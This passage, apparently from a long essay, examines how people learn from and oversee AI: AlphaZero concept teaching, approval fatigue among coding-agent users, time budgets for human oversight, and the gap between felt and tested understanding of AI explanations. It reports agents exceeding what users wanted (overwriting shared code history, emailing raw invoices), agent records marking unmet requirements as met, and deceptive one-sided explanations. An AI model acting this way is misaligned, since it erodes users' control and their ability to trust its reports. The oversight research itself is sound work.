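Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one. The condition picks out a concept that is more present in the line AlphaZero chose than in the rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant detail. The researchers did not have to name or guess the concept before the search began.

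To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions in which two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. They then filtered out concepts that they could not teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they chose a student version that picked the same move as the final version less than a fifth of the time in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

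A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each surviving concept from patterns in the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and from its activity on grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. A concept that passed the second filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, though some player may still have thought of it before.

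After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student program handled a concept as well as AlphaZero normally would after another 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This fits the suggestion that learning from a finished system can take much less work than making the discovery. However, the student was an earlier version of its teacher and stored its knowledge in the same form, an advantage no human pupil has.

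### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. In the first phase, each player solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second, the players saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's moves and predicted continuations. In the third, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, apparently counting the repeats.

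The players were given no name or description for any concept, so they had to learn each one from about four worked examples. In one puzzle, the player moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke a pawn move, and would then retreat it to the square the player had chosen. The pawn move exposes Black's king slightly, which is enough to make it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later, a trade chess players learn early on to avoid. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

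All four players' scores rose:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The last figure seems to be based on 16 puzzles in the final phase. With 15, the rise is 9 points. The players' combined score rose from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent.

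The last phase is a fair test of understanding, because the puzzles were new and the players had no help. But the players may not have been able to explain what they understood. The researchers described some of the concepts themselves but warned that their descriptions might miss part of the idea, and said it is not obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. A director who learned this way might make better choices and still be unable to justify them to her trustees.

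### How much of the gain came from teaching

The study had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so the players may have improved because the first round warmed them up, or because they realised that the natural move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, who look for surprising moves all the time. The researchers did include a comparison when they taught the student program. They also trained it on random positions, and it learned much less from those.

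The players also solved different puzzles before and after the teaching, which was necessary to test understanding. The researchers assigned the puzzles at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only four puzzles per concept, one set could easily be harder than the other. The player who started lowest gained most, and the player who started highest gained least. Either good teaching or luck in the first round could produce that pattern.

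Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. Their published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is less certain than they report. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

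Scoring raises a different problem, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is a much stronger player, so its move is usually a good guide. But a player could find another good move and get no credit, or get credit for guessing AlphaZero's move without understanding it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes players who named AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. Their answers counted as wrong, although they had seen the idea and only judged it to be worse.

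In chess, such a player has probably made a mistake, since the player and AlphaZero both want to win and AlphaZero is better at it. The director might also see exactly why an AI favours the long shot and still choose the sure programme. But she might be right to, because her aims may differ from the ones the AI has assumed. An AI that scored her understanding by whether she agreed with it would mark her down for having her own values. It would be better to ask her to predict what each grant would probably lead to.

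### Evidence from Go, and better explanations

Nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster experiment, with or without a control group. There is much more data on Go, a board game in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used an AI to evaluate 1.3 million moves by professional players. They compared play before AlphaGo's victory, in the following year and a half, and after October 2017, when free programs became available. They found that players learned from AI once they could see its reasoning as well as its moves, which the free programs made possible. That fits the grandmaster study, in which players saw whole lines of play. But the free programs also let professionals practise any position at home, so seeing the reasoning may not be the only reason they learned.

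*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) reports that Go players' moves improved sharply after superhuman AI arrived, even when the analysis leaves out every move that matched the AI's first choice. Copying memorised answers therefore can't explain all of the improvement. But the study had no comparison group of professionals without AI, so other changes in the game could have contributed.

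Most people would need more help than professionals do. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the sequences chess programs recommend are often too demanding for most players, especially non-experts. Schut and colleagues likewise expect that other learners may need more than examples. They suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds. Kim and colleagues would go further and apply their idea of an AI teacher that tracks what its pupil knows. The teacher, a language model that plays like AlphaZero, would invent a word for a new concept and set puzzles to suit the player. They have not tested this, and the owners of the SmartVault couldn't count on the cooperation it needs.

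A teacher's knowledge may also have limits that neither teacher nor pupil has noticed. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues studied only standard chess. It examines a different program, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level but plays Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order, at nearly amateur level. Someone who learned from that program could easily mistake a habit that suits familiar positions for a general principle.

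Language models can now explain a chess program's choices in words, but the explanations often don't hold for new positions. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, showed models four positions that followed a program's best move and four that followed a weaker one. The models had to name features that separated the two groups and write each one as a short piece of code. The researchers then tested each feature on 24 new positions, including eight near misses that resembled the good positions but had lost the advantage. A feature's score was its lowest accuracy across the three kinds of position.

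Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent. One of its features was that White's queen stood on one particular square and Black's on another, which was true of all the examples but also of every near miss. The director would be in a similar position if an AI gave her a reason that fitted her first two grants but misled her on the third.

Press and Golubev got better results by having each model build a list of features beforehand. The model proposed features one at a time, and the researchers kept those that appeared more often in winning positions than in losing ones, in a collection of 200,000 positions. To explain a move, their method picked the features from this list that best fitted the case. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6 per cent, but most of its explanations were still unreliable.

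They also asked 15 titled players to choose between the two kinds of explanation. The players preferred the new kind 59.9 per cent of the time, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no preference. Nobody tested whether reading the explanations helped the players find the next move.

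## Developers approving the work of AI agents: how much attention there is

The researchers gave each of the four grandmasters a few dozen deliberately chosen puzzles to study. Software developers who use AI agents can face more decisions than that in a morning, most of them trivial. A coding agent uses a language model to edit files and run commands until it finishes a task. A wrong command can delete a database or publish a password, so many agents ask the developer before they act. Studies of these developers show what happens when an AI asks people more questions than they have time to study.

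### The approval prompt

An approval prompt describes the agent's next action and lets the developer allow or refuse it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before every file change and command. This meant developers couldn't give it a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

When prompts are frequent and nearly always harmless, people stop paying attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are safe. The same users rejected 39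 per cent of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, so they do push back when asked about the whole approach.

Anthropic also tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain that fall, but not why about five in six testers missed the danger at the start. The testers had little to lose because they were working on a practice project, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product, an automatic check by a second AI model, which caught 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic has since made this check the default on most of its paid plans, so many developers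 now see far fewer prompts.

### What people miss when they look

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about their agents and then surveyed 115. Almost half of those interviewed described partial or no understanding of what their agents did, while 73 per cent of survey respondents claimed full understanding. Neither figure comes from a test, and people may find it easier to tick "full" than to explain what an agent is doing. Of the survey respondents who answered questions about approval prompts, about 48 per cent said they read them carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent.

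Most people said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete, and at requests they didn't expect. These rules are sensible, but they don't help when every step looks ordinary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent has put the raw invoices in the file.

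In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but put the user's instructions at the top and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one.

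| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving people more facts produced most of the improvement, but roughly doubled the time they took. It is less certain whether reorganising the facts helped. After adjustment, the last screen cut harmful approvals by about 8 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. These volunteers had only a dozen decisions to make and nothing else to do, so a developer in the middle of a project would probably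 miss more.

People also struggle to check an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

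The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent of the time when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist and linked each item to the evidence for it. Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 (77.1 per cent) with the new interface, compared with 35 (72.9 per cent) with the old one. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer good answers. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new interface,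 at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green ticks caused this increase. The interface showed a tick beside every requirement marked as met in the agent's record, even if the record was wrong.

The new design did save time. People who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

### Code that works before anyone understands it

Developers can also accept working code before anyone on the team can explain it or safely change it, expecting to deal with the consequences later. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) call the result comprehension debt in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*. One of the 20 coding-agent builders they interviewed said that a week's changes used to run to a few hundred lines but now reach 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had begun to give up reading them. Even at two seconds a line, reading 20,000 lines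 would take about 11 hours.

When nobody understands a program's code, some teams ask an AI to repair it. Others keep the specifications and tests so that an AI can rewrite the program from scratch. Neither remedy helps anyone understand the code. In a follow-up survey, only 54 per cent of the agent builders who rated repair called it effective, while 67 per cent thought rewriting was effective.

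For small pieces of code, the time a language model saves may be worth some loss of understanding. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a language model's help. The researchers then inserted errors into both pieces and into a third that the participants had never seen. Participants found 88.5 per cent of the errors in the code they had written alone, 80 per cent in the code they had written with the model and 66.9 per cent in the unfamiliar code. The model saved them about ten minutes of programming, and searching the code they had written with it took only half a minute longer than searching the code they had written alone. But they had written that code the same day, using a chatbot that left them much of the work. Oertel and colleagues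 cite another experiment in which students who built a website with an agent knew much less about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

The effort that understanding takes is clearer in larger tasks. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals half an hour and an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data contained no record of who had left. Unless someone steered it, the agent tended to invent that record from the same figures it then used to make predictions, so the model's accuracy looked excellent but was no evidence that it could predict who would leave.

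Afterwards the researchers tested participants on what they had built. The eight with the most data science experience scored 51 per cent on average, and the novices 22 per cent. Only two of the experts and none of the novices realised that the model's reasoning was circular. Expertise didn't help people who left everything to the agent, and three experts scored zero. The seven participants who understood their work best had finished 30 per cent of the task on average, while the other eleven whose understanding could be scored had finished 76 per cent. With so few people, this is only suggestive. The time limit also made participants choose between understanding their work and finishing it. The real version of the task allowed several days and would not have forced that choice, though deadlines at work do.

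### Seconds per action

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that a shortage of time will often limit oversight of AI more than the problem in the SmartVault example, where an AI might do something too complicated for its owners to understand. People could understand almost any single action if they studied it for long enough, but AI systems take too many actions for anyone to study them all that closely. Whoever runs the system has to decide how much human effort to spend on each action, and that amount determines how subtle a problem they can catch. Shlegeris thinks time is especially likely to be the main limit with early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. A company that spent its entire budget on one of their actions could probably work out whether it was dangerous, but no company will do that for every action.

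In its simplest form the budget is

t = H ÷ N,

where H is the human time available, N is the number of actions and t is the time for each. Anthropic says that prompts ask developers for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At the 33 seconds that Hossain's volunteers took with the best screen, 200 decisions would use up almost two hours, and people would still approve about a quarter of the harmful ones. The formula also treats actions as separate, when the request to send report.csv makes sense only to someone who knows the steps before it. As tasks get longer, each decision may need more time.

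Suppose the charity director's AI makes 300 choices a week on her behalf, about suppliers, wording, payments and grants, and she can spend two hours a week on them, or 24 seconds per choice. If she spends 84 minutes learning to compare the two grants, she has about seven seconds for each of the others, which is less than half what the volunteers spent on the simplest prompt. So the AI can't teach her about everything she might want to decide. It has to choose one or two questions to teach her about and settle the rest itself.

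The earlier budget rule asked whether a lesson was worth its cost. When lessons compete for the same two hours, the AI should compare what each gains per minute:

(q1 − q0) × L ÷ T.

The 84-minute lesson on the grants was worth $2,310, or $27.50 a minute. Suppose a ten-minute explanation raised her chance of choosing well by 30 percentage points on a question where a mistake would cost $2,000. It would be worth $600, or $60 a minute, so it should come first.

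### Who chooses the questions

The AI supplies every number in that comparison. If it underestimates how much the director would mind a certain kind of mistake, it won't ask her about it, and she won't know there was anything to correct. This can happen without the AI intending it. Whoever writes the rules for choosing questions, usually the company that built the AI, also strongly influences which decisions remain hers.

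A developer could write her own rules for which actions need her approval. Some developers already do this informally. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who leaves three or four coding sessions running without prompts, but goes back to checking each step when the work affects other teams. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Ting Yan that tested formal rules, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants had written in advance stopped less unwanted behaviour than either individual approvals or an automatic check. Participants had set most kinds of action to "ask", which prompted them to decide each time, and they then approved most of the unwanted actions themselves.

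As another safeguard, the director could review a few choices that the AI made without asking her, picked at random by something other than the AI. Reviewing five a week at 33 seconds each would take less than three minutes. If she would have wanted to make one in 20 of these choices herself, a week's sample would have a 23 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and ten weeks' samples would have a 92 per cent chance. She would still have to recognise it, which is the problem that teaching was supposed to solve.

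### Batching, reversible defaults and better selection

The limit on developers' attention may be less restrictive than calculated here, because a designer can group questions, make mistakes easy to undo, or get better at picking the questions that matter.

Grouping questions reduces interruptions, and two of the 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked for it. It also lets one lesson cover several questions that depend on the same idea. But each question still takes as long to think about, and Anthropic's testers grew less alert as the prompts added up, so developers could easily review a batch of 50 badly. Grouping also delays review. In a study of 48 people that Salerno and colleagues describe, participants preferred confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps to confirming it only at the end, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

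Making actions reversible helps more. Developers keep a history of their code and can restore an earlier version, which is why Anthropic lets its agent edit files inside a project without asking. But somebody has to notice a mistake before they can reverse it, and participants who had nearly four minutes per answer and knew their job was to judge it still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. Comprehension debt also makes changes harder to undo over time, because later code depends on code that nobody understands. Some actions can't be reversed at all, such as sending an email of invoices that the auditor has since opened.

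Better selection of which actions to send to a person has the strongest evidence. Anthropic's automatic check caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught six that it missed. In a separate test, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, if an AI sent only the blocked actions to a person, 200 ordinary actions a day would lead to less than one needless question a day on average.

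The check did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, missing 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the change's shared history, which the user never mentioned. So the check was weakest at judging what the user wanted, which the director's AI also needs to judge. Her two grants would be even harder to pick out, because both are legal, sensible and within budget, and neither looks dangerous. Past approvals are also a poor guide, since Salerno and colleagues warn that they may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference.

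Good selection of questions could also leave people less prepared for the ones they do get. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review decades of research on automation and argue that people who stop doing a task gradually lose the skills they need to supervise it. They recommend deliberate pauses in an agent's work, rotating the people who oversee it, and practice that keeps their skills up. All three take up some of the limited time people have for oversight. A director whose AI consulted her once a month would have more time for each question but know less about the work behind it, so the AI would have to teach her more background.

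## Readers of AI explanations: tested and felt understanding

Suppose the AI explains that background and then asks the director whether she has understood it. If she says yes, the AI has learned only that she feels she understands. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate their own understanding, especially of how something works.

Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this with everyday devices in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants practised using a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote out how the thing works, answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again. The second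 ratings were lower, by about half a standard deviation in two of the experiments. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People usually notice at once when they can't name a country's capital, but they can go years without noticing that their idea of how a zipper works is vague. Several of the director's six ideas are more like mechanisms than facts, such as why an average can be far from the most likely result. Her experience might not protect her from the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degrees, but not everyday topics.

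People can lower their second rating without having found a particular gap in their understanding. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2022) found that people who try to explain one thing, such as a zipper, also lower their ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. If the director struggles to explain averages and then marks herself down on all six ideas, her ratings don't show the AI which ones she needs to work on.

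### Lectures that felt better and taught less

An AI that compares two lessons by asking the director which was clearer may choose the one that taught less, because felt understanding doesn't always rise and fall with real learning. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students in introductory college physics courses to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to a class built around active work. Both groups covered identical content with the same handouts. Students in the active class did better when tested but thought they had learned less.

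Students who heard the lecture agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester and got the same result, with almost 150 students in all.

The researchers attribute this to the extra effort of active work, which students at first take as a sign that they are learning badly. They warn that universities could end up promoting worse teaching if they judge it by students' impressions. An AI that chose the director's lessons by her ratings could make the same mistake, dropping the hard practice cases and giving her more polished explanations. Students can discover the value of active classes over a semester, but the director has only 84 minutes. In *Are students learning as much as they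 think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that struggling is a sign of deep learning, and an AI could tell the director this before she starts.

### Clearer, more trusted and untested

Many AI products explain their output in fluent prose. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, studied how readers react to such prose, but measured only felt understanding and trust. They showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to explain a model's predictions, on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once without an explanation and once with one written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

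Agreement with "I understand how the model works" averaged 3.61 on a five-point scale for the charts alone and 3.96 with the explanations. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Nearly all of the rise in trust was statistically associated with the rise in felt understanding. People who rarely used such charts gained the most.

The researchers acknowledge that readers may have understood the charts better or only felt that they did. The ratings can't distinguish the two because nobody had to use the explanation for anything. Some of the added text was also closer to a recommendation than an explanation. According to the text about circuit boards, similar heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent. That is a good reason to trust a heatmap, but it doesn't explain how the model works. Truss and colleagues recommend adding comprehension checks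 and error-spotting tasks, particularly when the stakes are high.

### Feeling sure after an inaccurate explanation

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured both felt and tested understanding. They showed 200 graduates wavy lines and asked which of two labels a simulated AI would give each. The label depended on one short stretch of the line, where a peak meant A and a valley meant B. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could rarely find the important stretch by eye. The AI's explanation was highlighting on the line.

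For one group, the highlighting marked the right stretch. For three other groups, the researchers shifted it so that 85, 70 or 55 per cent overlapped with that stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines, with feedback after each, and then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the rule they thought the AI used and rated their own understanding.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Described the right rule | Agreed that they understood the AI |
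|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

The group with 85 per cent overlap got 62.5 per cent right, which was too close to the top group's score to show whether a small inaccuracy matters. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so people in the bottom two groups had learned almost nothing. They also scored close to chance during practice, when they saw the AI's real label after every prediction. Even so, nearly four in ten of them said they understood how the AI worked.

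A person's rating was also a poor guide to their score. The two were related only in the group with fully accurate highlighting, and mainly among people in that group who predicted well. Among those who got less than 80 per cent right, ratings were almost unrelated to scores.

The task was deliberately abstract, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. But people also misjudge their understanding when the subject is familiar. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes an experiment in which people predicted how a system would judge the sentiment of a sentence. When the researchers added noise to the system's estimates for individual words, people predicted its judgments less accurately but rated it as just as predictable. The researchers suspect that people mistook their own opinion of each sentence for knowledge of the system. The director has opinions about charities,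 so she could make the same mistake about an AI's advice on grants.

### Trusting wrong answers

An explanation does more damage when it makes a wrong answer look right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, and asked them whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The problems were maths, physics and chemistry questions from a very hard Indian entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgment.

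The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five formats. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw an argument that the answer was correct, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), or a summary of that trace.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
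| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |

Readers found the one-sided argument the most helpful, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. They accepted the fewest when they saw arguments on both sides.

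Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but in their data these explanations did help people tell right answers from wrong ones. With no explanation, people accepted right answers only 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 16 points with the one-sided argument, mostly because people accepted more of the right answers, and 21 points with either arguments on both sides or the reasoning trace. The samples were small, with about 100 judgments of wrong answers per format, and chance alone would often produce a difference as large as the one between 46.9 and 54.2 per cent.

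People judged answers less accurately when they found the model's reasoning trace helpful. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. The researchers couldn't control which traces people found helpful, so a confusing trace may have been a clue that the model had gone wrong. Even so, a director who wants to avoid funding the wrong programme should be cautious about a one-sided explanation that she finds satisfying.

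### Learning by chatting

Conversation could help, because readers can ask about whatever they missed, or hurt, because they can leave all the work to the chatbot. *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment on this with 102 university students that measured both felt and tested understanding. Students saw four questions and predicted how well they could explain the answers. One group then put the questions to a version of ChatGPT that gave answers prepared by the researchers, a second group read the same answers as plain text, and a control group had no material. All the students then wrote their explanations and rated them.

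Students who used the chatbot lowered their ratings of their own understanding the most after writing an explanation. Their explanations were also less accurate than those of students who read the same words as plain text. Since the wording was identical, something about the chat must have made the difference, though the three groups were small, with 102 people in total. Perhaps students studied the plain text but treated the chatbot's reply as having settled the question. The drop in the chatbot users' ratings is encouraging because it means that trying to write an explanation corrected some of their overconfidence.

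Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, also measured both confidence and knowledge, in 397 conversations about politics. The 152 participants, in the United States and India, answered questions on an issue such as crime or air quality, discussed it with a chatbot, and answered the questions again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to act as a tutor, work from a set of news articles and leave the final answers to the participant, but it still wrote about seven times as many words as the participants did.

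Furniturewala and colleagues found that people gained more confidence, but not significantly more knowledge, in conversations where explanation made up more of what the chatbot wrote. The researchers argue that explanation helps people learn by getting them to think harder, but the effect they report through harder thinking is negative, which would mean that more explanation went with less learning. Their finding about effort is clearer. Longer conversations went with larger gains in knowledge among people who used more reflective words, such as "realize" and "think", and made little difference for others.

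Nobody assigned people to receive more explanation or to think harder, so these links may have other causes. For example, people who already felt confident might have led the chatbot to give longer explanations. Researchers have also measured a ballot chatbot's effect on overconfidence among California voters.

### Why reading feels like knowing

Gaviria and Corredor review evidence that people usually judge what they know from cues rather than by searching their memory for all of it. One of the most important cues is fluency, the feeling that something is easy to process. Fluency is often a sensible cue, because things we know well come to mind easily. It is much less reliable with a language model, which can write equally smooth sentences about a simple idea and a difficult one. The director may find a paragraph on uncertain odds easy to read and conclude that the topic is easy to understand.

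Text may raise readers' confidence even when it is irrelevant. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) traced a rise in confidence to the mere presence of extra text, though their readers were language models standing in for people.

People also mistake knowledge they can get elsewhere for their own. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues mention this as one possible cause of the illusion. Someone with a phone in their pocket, for example, may feel that they know whatever they could look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends the idea to AI and predicts that such illusions will grow as outside information becomes easier to get. The director would run this risk if an AI calculated every average for her.

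People can also confuse being able to use something with understanding it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. Someone asked to rate how well they understand the speaker may then give a high rating because they can operate it. Similarly, the director could learn which column to look at in an AI's table of grants without knowing what would change the figures in it.

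Finally, people who only read an explanation never try to recall it, so they don't find out what they missed. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports on a study in which most participants pasted questions into a chatbot and accepted the answers with little checking. They were highly confident even when their answers were wrong. Rozenblit and Keil's participants, by contrast, lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to write an explanation.

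### Explanations that do teach

Explanations can still be useful. With accurate highlighting, 23 of Baer's 51 participants predicted at least 80 per cent of the labels correctly. Nobody in the groups with 70 or 55 per cent overlap scored above 75 per cent. Every kind of explanation that Palod and colleagues tried raised the share of correct judgments, from 53.8 per cent with no explanation to between 56.2 and 60.4 per cent.

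Professionals can benefit too. The factory inspectors caught more defects with heatmaps, and Truss and colleagues cite research in which written explanations from language models improved diagnoses in radiology. But those professionals had the explanations in front of them while they worked, so the results don't show what they could do without that help.

The evidence is strongest for making the learner do something. Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned students to active classes and kept the content the same, so the activity probably caused the extra learning. The chats about politics are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. For the director, this means working out a grant's average before the AI shows her the answer, even if she finds that slower and less pleasant than reading.

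Contrast seems to help too, though Palod's result needs repeating with more people. An AI could give the director the best case for the long shot alongside the best case against it. This would also make it harder for the AI to steer her by choosing which true facts to mention, provided it argued both cases equally well. A deceptive explanation could still include a deliberately weak case for one side.

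Feedback shows learners where they are wrong, and the practice software described earlier relied on it. Feedback alone wasn't enough in Baer's experiment, where all four groups received it on 20 lines. The group with accurate highlighting was, on average, reliably better than guessing by the seventh line. The groups with less accurate highlighting never did reliably better than guessing, because each time they were corrected, the highlighting led them back to the wrong place. If an AI is wrong about the director's odds, more practice won't fix her understanding of the grants.

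Of the 51 people who received accurate highlighting, practice and feedback, 28 still scored below 80 per cent. Some of them may never have worked out how to read the highlighting. When describing the rule, six people in that group mentioned only the coloured areas, not the line underneath.

### What "I understand" is worth

Baer's figures allow a rough estimate of how much an AI learns when someone says they understand. Suppose it has given a reader either the accurate highlighting or the version with 55 per cent overlap, and each is equally likely. The reader then says they understand. People said so 59 per cent of the time with the accurate version and 37 per cent of the time with the other, so the chance that this reader had the accurate one is

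0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 0.37) = 0.61.

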